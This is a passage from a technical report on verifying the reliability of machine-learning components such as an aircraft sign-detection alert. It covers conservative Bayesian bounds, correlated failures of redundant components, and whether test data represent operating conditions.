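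$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\phi)(1-b)^n + \phi\,(1-b)}.$$

The last term represents a component that is barely unacceptable and whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so it passes a test of any length with probability $1-b$.

The table applies the method to the braking alert, with 90% prior confidence that the goal of one loss in 50,000 is met and 1% doubt about independence. For the last column, the best achievable rate is one loss in a million, and signs were detected before and after the lost one.

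| Encounters | Independence certain, no loss | 1% doubt, no loss | 1% doubt, one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,150 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 25% |
| 22,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 76% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 62% | 99.8% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 88% |

### Why more successes can lower confidence

In the third column, confidence peaks at about 22,000 encounters and then declines, although the alert has lost no signs. A long clean run could mean that the alert meets its engineering goal, or that it is unacceptable and the test could not reveal this. An alert that loses one sign in 50,000 has only a 14% chance of completing 100,000 encounters without a loss, whereas an unacceptable alert has a 99.98% chance under perfect correlation. The longer the clean run, the more it favours the second explanation, even though the assessor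 initially gave that explanation a probability of only 1%.

Salako and Zhao give practical interpretations of perfect correlation. The test demands may all have been easy, by chance or because the testers made an error in generating them. Or the oracle that judges the outputs may be unable to recognise failures. In either case, the assessor would learn nothing new from another 100,000 successes.

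The decline also depends on how little of the prior the assessor has specified. Under the worst-case prior, a good alert only just meets its goal. Suppose the assessor can also justify 50% confidence that the alert loses at most one sign in a million. By the same reasoning, confidence after 100,000 clean encounters is then 98.1% instead of 92.4%, because an alert that good would probably pass the test.

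If the doubt about independence is as large as the doubt about the goal, 10% in this example, confidence starts at 90% and falls from the first encounter onward. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to gather enough evidence about the component before they begin operational testing, because otherwise even a perfect test result will lower confidence.

### Why a failure can help

After 100,000 encounters, confidence is higher in the alert that lost one sign (99.7%) than in the one that lost none (92.4%). Under perfect correlation, all outcomes would be the same, so a single loss among many successes rules it out. The loss also shows that the test and its oracle can reveal a failure. The assessor must then assign the doubt about independence to weaker correlation, under which an unacceptable alert is less likely to produce such a long run of successes.

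The benefit comes late. At 22,000 encounters, the loss reduces confidence from 98% to 76%. In Salako and Zhao's own example of a fleet of self-driving cars, each further failure substantially increases the distance the cars must drive, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

Salako and Zhao conclude that after a failure, confidence can eventually approach certainty. The braking example supports this only over a certain range, since confidence has fallen back to 88% by 500,000 encounters. An alert that only just meets its goal would lose ten signs on average in that many encounters, so one loss is again suspiciously few. Correlation just short of perfect becomes the better explanation for so few losses.

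Some prior beliefs make a test with failures useless, however long it runs. If the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor is at least as confident of positive dependence as of the goal, the worst-case confidence is zero. It is also zero if the failures are few and clustered and the assessor is at least that confident of negative dependence. In both cases, the prior evidence for the component is too weak to exclude the pessimistic explanations.

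### When assuming independence is harmless

The assumption does little harm when the test is short. At 4,150 encounters, the 1% doubt lowers confidence in the alert by only 0.6 percentage points. It also does little harm if the software may be free of faults. A faultless program passes a test of any length, so further successes do not make it less plausible that the software is good. Salako and Zhao give the example of a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is free of faults. Confidence in its bound rises with each success but levels off below certainty, because the test cannot distinguish a faultless system from one whose results are perfectly correlated.

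This exception does not apply to learned components, since their developers expect them to fail on some inputs. For software that cannot be faultless, Salako and Zhao calculate a 99% confidence bound after 100,000 clean tests. The bound is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ if the assessor is certain of independence, but about 0.1 if the assessor has even 0.35% confidence in positive dependence. It rises so abruptly because 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt, and once the possibility of perfect correlation accounts for that 1%, no small bound can reach the required confidence.

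### The extension of November 2025

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, again assume that demands are independent, so their paper doesn't extend the results on correlation. They change the question to how likely the software is to handle the next $m$ demands without a failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than a bound on a failure rate. The assessor may now divide the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and state a probability for each.

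Earlier papers solved such problems one at a time, often by different methods. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution. The worst prior again places each interval's probability on a single value, usually one end of the interval. The exact values depend on the answer itself, so they are found by repeated approximation. As the intervals become narrower, the result approaches the one a complete prior would give.

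They measure the disadvantage of stating less about the prior by considering an assessor whose beliefs agree with a uniform prior, under which all failure probabilities are equally plausible. The aim is a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands correctly. The second column uses the whole uniform prior, while the third uses only the probabilities it gives to three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000.

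| Failures in the test | Demands needed with the complete prior | Demands needed with three intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the complete prior reduces the amount of testing by a factor of ten, but this reduction comes entirely from details of the prior that the assessor may be unable to defend. The factor falls to about five at nine failures, but the gap does not close as failures accumulate.

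Once a failure has occurred, two intervals are no longer enough. The worst prior would place the good interval's probability on a component that never fails, which the failure rules out. The remaining probability could then all lie on a component that nearly always fails, so the conservative answer would be zero regardless of the number of successes. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable and evidence that it is not perfect, which is easy to get for a learned component.

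### Where the prior beliefs come from

How much the method reduces testing depends on the prior. In the self-driving car example, the 69 million miles raise confidence from 90% to 95%, and the assessor needs other evidence to justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that met their goals in long service, and then allowing for doubts about those records. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this use of earlier systems for software that may be faultless. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in similar terms, with the assurance process supplying the prior confidence and flight tests needing to add only enough for the first months of service with a few aircraft.

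Few learned components have comparable predecessors with long service records. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of such components, notes that the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 recognises arguments from proven use but does not explain how to construct them for machine learning. Zhao and colleagues would base much of the confidence on conventional safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle when the learned part fails, since engineers can verify these by established methods. The braking alert has no such subsystem. Its backup is the pilot, and the safety objective already accounts for the pilot's lookout.

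Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a study mainly about incomplete failure records, reply that formal methods exist for turning expert judgement into probabilities. The NUREG-1150 assessments of nuclear risk used them for quantities with too little data. These methods are meant to make judgements transparent and reduce bias, since no objectively correct prior exists. In the *Unnecessity* paper, Salako and Zhao call the elicitation of priors an open problem, and Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper still leaves the best way to elicit even partial beliefs to future work. The conservative method leaves an assessor fewer beliefs to justify, but the few that remain have a large effect on the result.

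### Whether regulators can accept the result

The nuclear precedent shows that a safety assessment can include elicited probabilities. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also includes the conservative method for combining prior confidence with road testing, provided the tests use the same version of the software. Acceptance may still be difficult. Strigini (2023) observed in a workshop talk that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy about a second probability that describes uncertainty about the first. He considers the distinction between the two often an illusion, but he also asked whether keeping them apart might benefit society by preventing some forms of corruption in the approval process.

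That concern seems reasonable. A manufacturer that needs 4,150 encounters at 90% prior confidence and 28,600 at 10% has a strong incentive to find experts who say 90%. The conservative method protects against unjustified detail in the prior, but not against an inflated $\theta$. Strigini (2025) proposes a "backup" argument as a partial safeguard. It gives a weaker limit on the failure probability in case the main claim is wrong. This limits the risk in early operation, though he notes that it stops helping after a while. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) combines conservative bounds with staged deployment.

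### How sensitive the answer is

For the braking alert, a 3% doubt about independence limits confidence to 95.2%. A 5% doubt limits it to 92.9%, so no clean test, however long, can support a claim at 95% confidence. An assessor can hardly justify choosing 3% over 5%, yet that choice determines whether the alert passes.

The authors respond that assessors should vary every stated belief and see whether the conclusion changes. If changing a belief changes the conclusion, that belief needs more evidence; otherwise, its exact value is unimportant. Salako and Muhammad (2026) repeat the check on independence using a Markov chain with separate states for false alarms and misses. In their example, assuming independence again gives the most optimistic result, and if there is any doubt about independence, confidence eventually falls to zero as clean results accumulate. The decline comes later when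 the assessor has more confidence in independence and in the engineering goal.

The Klotz model is also limited, because it links each outcome only to the one before, treats all failures alike, and keeps the correlation constant throughout the test. Salako and Zhao propose working in steps, so an assessor who doubts the Klotz model can repeat the analysis with a more general model that contains it as a special case.

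Popov, also of City St George's, University of London, has questioned whether the method is conservative. He compared a version that ignored differences in driving conditions with an ordinary Bayesian model that included them, and the conservative method's results were sometimes more optimistic. Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but reply that the guarantee applies only to a given model and given evidence. The conservative method would have given the more cautious answer if it had also included the driving conditions. The reply is correct, but it means that "conservative" describes the choice of prior and not the whole assessment. Popov (2026) presented both approaches in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an April keynote talk.

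## Whether redundant components fail independently

A manufacturer that cannot test one component for long enough may install two that do the same job, so that the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Showing a rate of one in a million directly takes about 3 million demands without a failure, whereas showing one in 1,000 takes about 3,700 for each component, including an allowance for combining two bounds. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) made this argument for automated vehicles. It also warned that sensors with overlapping fields of view are redundant but not necessarily independent.

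Without independence, the result depends on the correlation $r$ between the two components' failures on the same demand. For two components with the same failure probability $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$ and $r = 0.1$, the joint failure probability is about $10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher than it would be if the components failed independently. It would stay within twice the independent value only if $r$ were about 0.001 or less. When $r$ is much larger than $p$, the joint probability is roughly $rp$, so at $r = 0.1$ adding the second component makes the system only ten times more reliable, however good the two components are.

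### Independently written programs

Doubts about independence first arose over *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

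Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. One version from the University of Virginia failed 71 times, and each time the same two versions from the University of California also failed.

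Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume independent failures can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but not that the technique is useless, and they limited the finding to the program they had studied. Some proponents of the technique criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

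Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a general explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs that teams might write for the task that fail on input $x$. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \big(\mathrm{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

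The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each input in a certain 1% causes one program in ten to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands on average, so two programs would fail together once in 1,000,000 demands if their failures were independent. They actually fail together once in 10,000 demands, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

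In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric error of computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

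Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, the expected number of joint failures under independence implies an average of only about 0.3 for groups of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes reporting the fraction of the expected improvement that voting achieves, where the expectation assumes independent failures. A ratio of that kind would be 66% here, even though the groups failed about 400 times as often as they would have if failures were independent. The ratio helps show whether voting is worthwhile, but a safety assessment needs the failure rate itself.

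### The 2021 study of redundant neural networks

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines whether redundancy could make it feasible to show that automated cars drive better than people. Its baseline is German traffic in 2019, with at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. The paper requires the car to be 10 to 100 times safer and allows perception errors to cause only a tenth to a half of the remaining risk. With one labelled frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, testing this would take between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling even the lower number would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

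Two independent subsystems would reduce the best case to 52 million frames, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion. The 52 million figure treats each kilometre as one demand. If each frame were a demand, the same formula would give about 5 million, so the benefit of independence also depends on whether one assumes it per kilometre or per frame.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks with the same or different data, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights.

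| Training data of the two networks | Correlation on handwritten letters | Correlation on small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Even when the two networks differed in everything, each misread about 10% of the letters, and by the joint failure formula both misread about 6.5% of them. If the networks failed independently, both would misread only 1.1%.

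If shared difficulty explained all of the correlation, the correlation would disappear among equally difficult images. The researchers sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For networks with separate data, the correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group but was close to 1 in the most confident one. A second network is thus least useful when both are confident. Wrong labels in the test data may contribute to the high correlation among confident predictions, since they make all good networks appear to fail together.

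Next, they tried to train for independence by penalising a network for giving probability to its partner's wrong answers. The heaviest penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A moderate penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. Penalising the correlation itself made it negative but improved the pair's accuracy less.

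Five networks fell further short of independence. If each network reads 91% of letters correctly and their errors are independent, all five should be wrong on about six letters in a million. In fact, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters, or about 3% with the best penalty.

To imitate different sensors, the researchers used 3D-MNIST, a collection of three-dimensional handwritten digits. They rotated each digit to several angles, flattened it into images and gave each of the five networks its own view. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, much lower than with separate training data, although each network was also less accurate. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% or so expected if they failed independently. Training for independence brought no further improvement.

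Gottschalk and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and say the findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, laser scanners and radar. With the correlations they found, redundancy would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

### Later measurements on object detectors

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on real camera images and another on real laser scans of the same nuScenes scenes, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts.

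| Distance | Camera misses | Laser misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, which is Eckhardt and Lee's mechanism, but the sensors' misses remain correlated within every distance band. At close range the correlation is 0.16, and joint misses are less than twice as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently. If each component failed only once in 1,000 demands, the same correlation would make joint failures about 160 times as frequent as under independence.

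It is unknown whether the correlation would stay the same at such low failure rates. These detectors miss far more objects than a safety component could be allowed to, and the study counts misses in single frames. It also does not separate the effects of weather and light, which could make the correlation much higher on some days than on others.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares two kinds of redundancy in a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong about 19.4% of the objects in an average image, counting both misses and false detections. When the same model processed images from five cameras mounted side by side, all five results were wrong for 9.7% of objects. Five different models using one camera were all wrong for 4.4%. If five detectors with the single detector's error rate failed independently, all five would be wrong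 for about 0.03%.

Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, shared errors on 14.5% of objects, while one of them and a detector of a different design shared errors on 7.8%. These are lower limits on the combined system's error rate, which would be higher unless the system always picked the right answer when its detectors disagreed. A system that accepts a sign whenever either detector reports one also accepts the false alarms of both.

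### Testing the pair

The surest way to verify a joint failure rate is to run both components on the same demands and count only the demands on which both fail. The usual bound then applies to that count, as if the pair were one component. Verifying a limit of $10^{-4}$ requires about 30,000 demands without a joint failure, and a limit of $10^{-6}$ requires about 3 million. This method does not assume that the components fail independently of each other, but the demands must still be independent.

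Measuring the correlation first does not shorten the test. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that $r$ is as small as $p$ takes about $2.7/p^2$ demands, or 2.7 million for $p = 10^{-3}$. The evidence about $r$ comes from joint failures, which are just as rare whichever quantity testers calculate from them.

The braking alert's objective is to lose at most one sign in 5,000. The correlation between the failures of two redundant detectors determines whether testing them separately reduces the number of encounters needed. The table shows how often each detector could lose a sign with the alert still meeting this objective, and how many encounters without a loss each would need for a combined confidence of 95%.

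| Correlation | Permitted losses for each detector | Encounters for each detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 71 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 509 | 1,900 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,400 |

Testing the pair directly takes 15,000 encounters. At a correlation of 0.4, two separate tests would take about the same number in total, and the applicant would still have to justify that figure. Testing the pair directly is therefore better for an objective this modest.

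The stricter the reliability requirement, the harder it is to test whether components fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with two programs that each fail once in $10^5$ hours, so independence predicts a joint failure once in $10^{10}$ hours. If the actual rate is once in $10^7$ hours, a test lasting 100 years has a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The testers might then take this as proof of independence and claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for programs of low or moderate reliability, but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

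Testers also need an oracle that does not rely on the components. If two detectors miss the same sign, they agree that there is no sign, so comparing their outputs overlooks the failures that the test is supposed to count. This undermines a common argument, described by Knight and Leveson, that having two versions makes testing cheaper because testers can accept any output on which both agree.

### What the architecture can add

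Engineers can reduce the correlation by removing shared causes of failure. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to treat physical hardware faults as independent if the units have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. These measures do not address design errors. A learned component's design includes the training images, the labelling rules and the specification of what counts as a sign, and two suppliers may share all three.

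Combining different types of sensor helps in some conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar's range measurements. But it also lists faults that this redundancy does not protect against, including software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. The paper describes combinations of bad weather and worn sensors whose symptoms resemble ordinary variation in the scene, so detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

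*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* accepts different sensor channels trained on independent data as support for assuming that failures are independent. Results from Gottschalk and colleagues and from Cao and colleagues suggest that this support is weak unless the joint failure rate has been measured. The framework recommends explicitly modelling any common cause that engineers can identify. If the cause occurs with probability $c$ per demand and always defeats both components, and each component otherwise fails independently with probability $p$, the joint failure probability is approximately $c + p^2$.

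Leaving even a rare common cause off the list can make the estimated joint failure rate far too low. Suppose that a tarpaulin or a parked vehicle hides the sign from both sensors once in 100,000 encounters. If the two components also each fail independently once in 1,000 encounters for other reasons, they fail together about 11 times as often as independence predicts. To claim a joint rate near one in a million, the applicant would have to show that all common causes together, including any that nobody has thought of, occur less than once in a million encounters.

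## Whether test data represent operation

A confidence bound from a test applies in service only if the testers drew their inputs from the operational profile, so that each kind of input was as likely to appear in the test as it is in use. Pai's sum for the error rate already contains this premise, so testers who draw inputs from a different distribution measure a different sum. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that Pai's sum equals the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

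A test set has *coverage* if every condition in the operational design domain appears in it, and *representativeness* if each condition appears in the same proportion as in operation. Developers often collect equal amounts of data from each condition so that the network learns all of them, which gives good coverage but the wrong proportions. Recordings from one airport in July may have the right proportions for July but contain no snow.

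A condition missing from the test data can by itself cause more failures than a safety objective allows. The braking alert is allowed to lose one sign in 5,000. Suppose snow is falling in one encounter in 2,000 and the test includes none of these encounters. The alert could then lose every sign in snow without the test revealing it, and those losses alone would be 2.5 times the number allowed.

### Correcting the proportions

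Wrong proportions are easier to repair than missing conditions, provided that the testers record the condition of each input. They calculate an error rate $\hat p_i$ for each condition and average these rates using the conditions' shares of operation, $w_i$:

$$\hat p = \sum_i w_i\,\hat p_i.$$

In the following invented example, the testers take one image from each of 10,000 independent encounters, 2,500 in each condition.

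| Condition | Misses in 2,500 images | Miss rate | Share of operation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 50 | 2% | 80% | 1.60% |
| Rain | 200 | 8% | 12% | 0.96% |
| Night | 250 | 10% | 6% | 0.60% |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 40% | 2% | 0.80% |
| All | 1,500 | 15% | 100% | 3.96% |

The network missed 15% of the signs in the test, more than Pai's limit of 10%, but it would miss only about 4% in operation. At an airport where 20% of encounters have a low sun and 62% have clear daylight, the same test results give a miss rate of 10.8%, which is above the limit.

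Reweighting cannot correct differences within a condition. If all the test images of rain show drizzle, reweighting them will not show how the network performs in a downpour.

The shares are usually estimates too, and their uncertainty belongs in the bound. If the testers use $n_i$ images from condition $i$, and the manufacturer estimates the shares from $N$ randomly chosen encounters in service, the variance is approximately

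$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i^2 - p^2\Big).$$

The 95% upper bound in the example is 4.3% if the shares are known exactly, since only the first term then matters, and 4.7% if they are estimated from 200 encounters. In the latter case, the second term makes up three quarters of the variance, mainly because the 2% share for low sun comes from only about four encounters. More records of operation would therefore lower the bound, while more test images would barely change it. Collecting such records takes fairly little work, because someone only has to note the light and the weather, not label every sign.

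When failures are rare, a test may produce none to reweight. Let $v_i$ be the share of condition $i$ in the test. After $n$ encounters without a failure, the 95% bound is approximately

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}\,\max_i \frac{w_i}{v_i},$$

because in the worst case all failures occur in the condition that the test underrepresents most. Suppose that the alert completes 15,000 encounters without losing a sign, but that low sun makes up 0.4% of the test and 2% of operation. The bound is then $10^{-3}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

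### Testing hard conditions more often

Testers may also depart from the operational profile on purpose, to see more failures. In *importance sampling*, they draw each input $x$ with a probability $q(x)$ of their choosing, and then weight each failure by the ratio of its operational probability to its test probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_f(x_i)\,\frac{\Pr_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

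Suppose 1% of encounters are hard and testers draw half of their 1,000 test encounters from this group. Each hard encounter has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and each easy one a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. If the component fails in 100 of the hard encounters and none of the easy ones, the estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.02/1{,}000 = 0.002$. A thousand encounters drawn from the operational profile would have produced about two failures, too few to measure the rate well.

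The estimate is less certain than the 100 failures suggest. At 95% confidence, the 500 easy encounters show only that the component fails in at most 0.6% of such cases, which is three times the overall estimate. A single failure among them would have doubled the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed to measure failures where the testers expect them, but it does little to rule out failures elsewhere. If the testers give some inputs no chance of selection, the estimate omits any failures on them.

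### The vision-based landing study

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, apply a more elaborate version of this idea to an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The network finds the corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. A notional hazard analysis classes a missed runway as a major failure, at level C, and limits its probability to $10^{-4}$ per approach.

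The certification set consists of 3,488 real images from nine flights, about a tenth of all the data. A separate team withholds it from the developers, and no landing sequence contributes images to both training and certification. The developers deliberately train on every runway where the aircraft is expected to operate, which they call "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for a cargo airline with fixed routes, but the test results do not apply to runways missing from the training data.

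Nine flights are too few to establish the required failure probability, however many images they supplied. If each flight included one approach and the network never missed the runway, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability would still be 28% per approach. Demonstrating a probability of $10^{-4}$ directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure probability in a flight simulator, using a method from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). Two numbers describe each simulated image: the distance to the runway and the glide slope angle (the angle of the descent path). The simulator draws the runway as the camera would see it, and the network either detects the runway or fails to.

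A *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical stand-in for the simulator and network, then predicts the probability of failure at untested combinations of distance and angle. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on nearby results and also gives its uncertainty. In every round, the algorithm selects three new points to simulate:

- a point where the prediction is very uncertain
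- a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure
- a random point in the predicted failure region, with likelier inputs chosen more often

The first two rules also favour inputs that are likely in operation, but this preference fades as the search continues. After the last round, the algorithm evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. The estimated failure probability is the share of the operational probability that falls on points where the surrogate predicts a failure:

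$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_j \Pr_X(x_j)\,\hat g(x_j)}{\sum_j \Pr_X(x_j)}.$$

Here $\hat g(x_j)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at grid point $x_j$ and 0 otherwise.

Moss and colleagues' search found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, where sampling from the assumed profile would have found about six. Their estimate of the failure probability was $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$ and settled after just over 400 images. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true failure probability. Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 images, and reported the same estimate, which is 58 times their limit.

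The matching figures are weak confirmation, because the two papers assume different profiles. The glide slope angle varies around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees in one and 0.3 in the other. An angle more than one degree from 3 is about 53 times as likely with the larger standard deviation. The distances also follow different distributions, so agreement to two digits would be a surprising coincidence. Moss and colleagues emphasise that the result depends largely on the assumed profile and recommend learning the profile from recorded flights.

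The estimate and the requirement also have different units. The estimate is the probability of missing the runway at one randomly chosen point, whereas the requirement covers a whole approach, during which the camera takes many images and conventional software tracks the runway from one to the next. Comparing them would require a conversion like Pai's for the 12 images of a sign, and correlated errors would cause the same difficulties.

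For a deterministic network, the method gives no confidence bound either. The surrogate may be wrong between the tested points, and a failure region that the search misses could contain more than $10^{-4}$ of the operational probability. Adding parameters such as weather and time of day would make such regions harder to find, because an equally fine grid over six parameters would have $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points.

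Durand and colleagues suggest that an applicant could respond to the failed requirement by improving the network in the regions where it fails, or by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the limit. Because the applicant would choose this boundary after seeing the simulated failures, they should confirm the result with a new search within the smaller domain.

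### Validating the simulator

The estimate describes the real aircraft only if the network fails on the same inputs in the simulator as in flight. Both papers propose flying a selection of the simulated points and comparing the outputs. The selection should include points where the simulator predicts failures, but some of these are too dangerous to fly.

A few hundred matching results would not be enough. If the network detected the runway in 300 independent flight tests at randomly chosen points where the simulator predicted a detection, the simulator could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong at up to 1% of such points. That is 100 times the failure probability that the applicant wants to demonstrate. Reducing this figure to $10^{-4}$ would take about 30,000 independent points, which is also the number of approaches needed for the direct test. One flight passes through many points, but they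 are not independent because they share the same weather, runway and camera.

A simulator is therefore better at finding failures, which engineers can investigate one by one, than at proving that failures are rare. It can still help prove this if engineers have other reasons to believe that the task is harder in simulation than in reality.

### Dividing the input space into small cells

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the weighted average from a few named conditions to thousands of small *cells*. Each cell contains inputs so similar that they should all have the same correct label. The weight $w_i$ is now the probability that an input in operation falls in cell $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong.

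To measure $p_i$, testers generate many inputs within the cell and count the wrong outputs. This measures *local robustness*, the model's ability to give the right answer despite small changes to an input. Testers use one known label for the whole cell, relying on the observation that in common image datasets, images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart.

To estimate the weights, Dong and colleagues use *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each recorded input with a small smooth hump and adds up the humps. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the overall error rate is

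$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_i \Big( p_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(w_i) + w_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\operatorname{Var}(p_i) \Big),$$

so uncertainty about the profile enters the bound cell by cell. They try the method on three artificial datasets in which each input is a point in a square.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by the profile |
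|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the weights raise the error rate by almost two thirds because many inputs lie near the border between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes. The 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper lists a variance of 0.000004, but the bound follows only if this number is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be 0.88%.

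The gap between the weighted error and the ordinary test error is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile. If so, both figures estimate the same quantity, yet they differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. A likely reason is that a cell with no recorded data takes its label from a majority vote of the model's own predictions, so a cell that the model gets entirely wrong counts as free of errors. The gap is smallest for the dense dataset, which fits this explanation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the vote is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

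With images, there are far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile from these, and test a random selection of cells around known images. They treat the uncertainty in the profile and in each cell's error rate as negligible, so the bound reflects only the uncertainty from the random selection. It therefore omits the uncertainty about the weights for images, the inputs whose profile is hardest to estimate.

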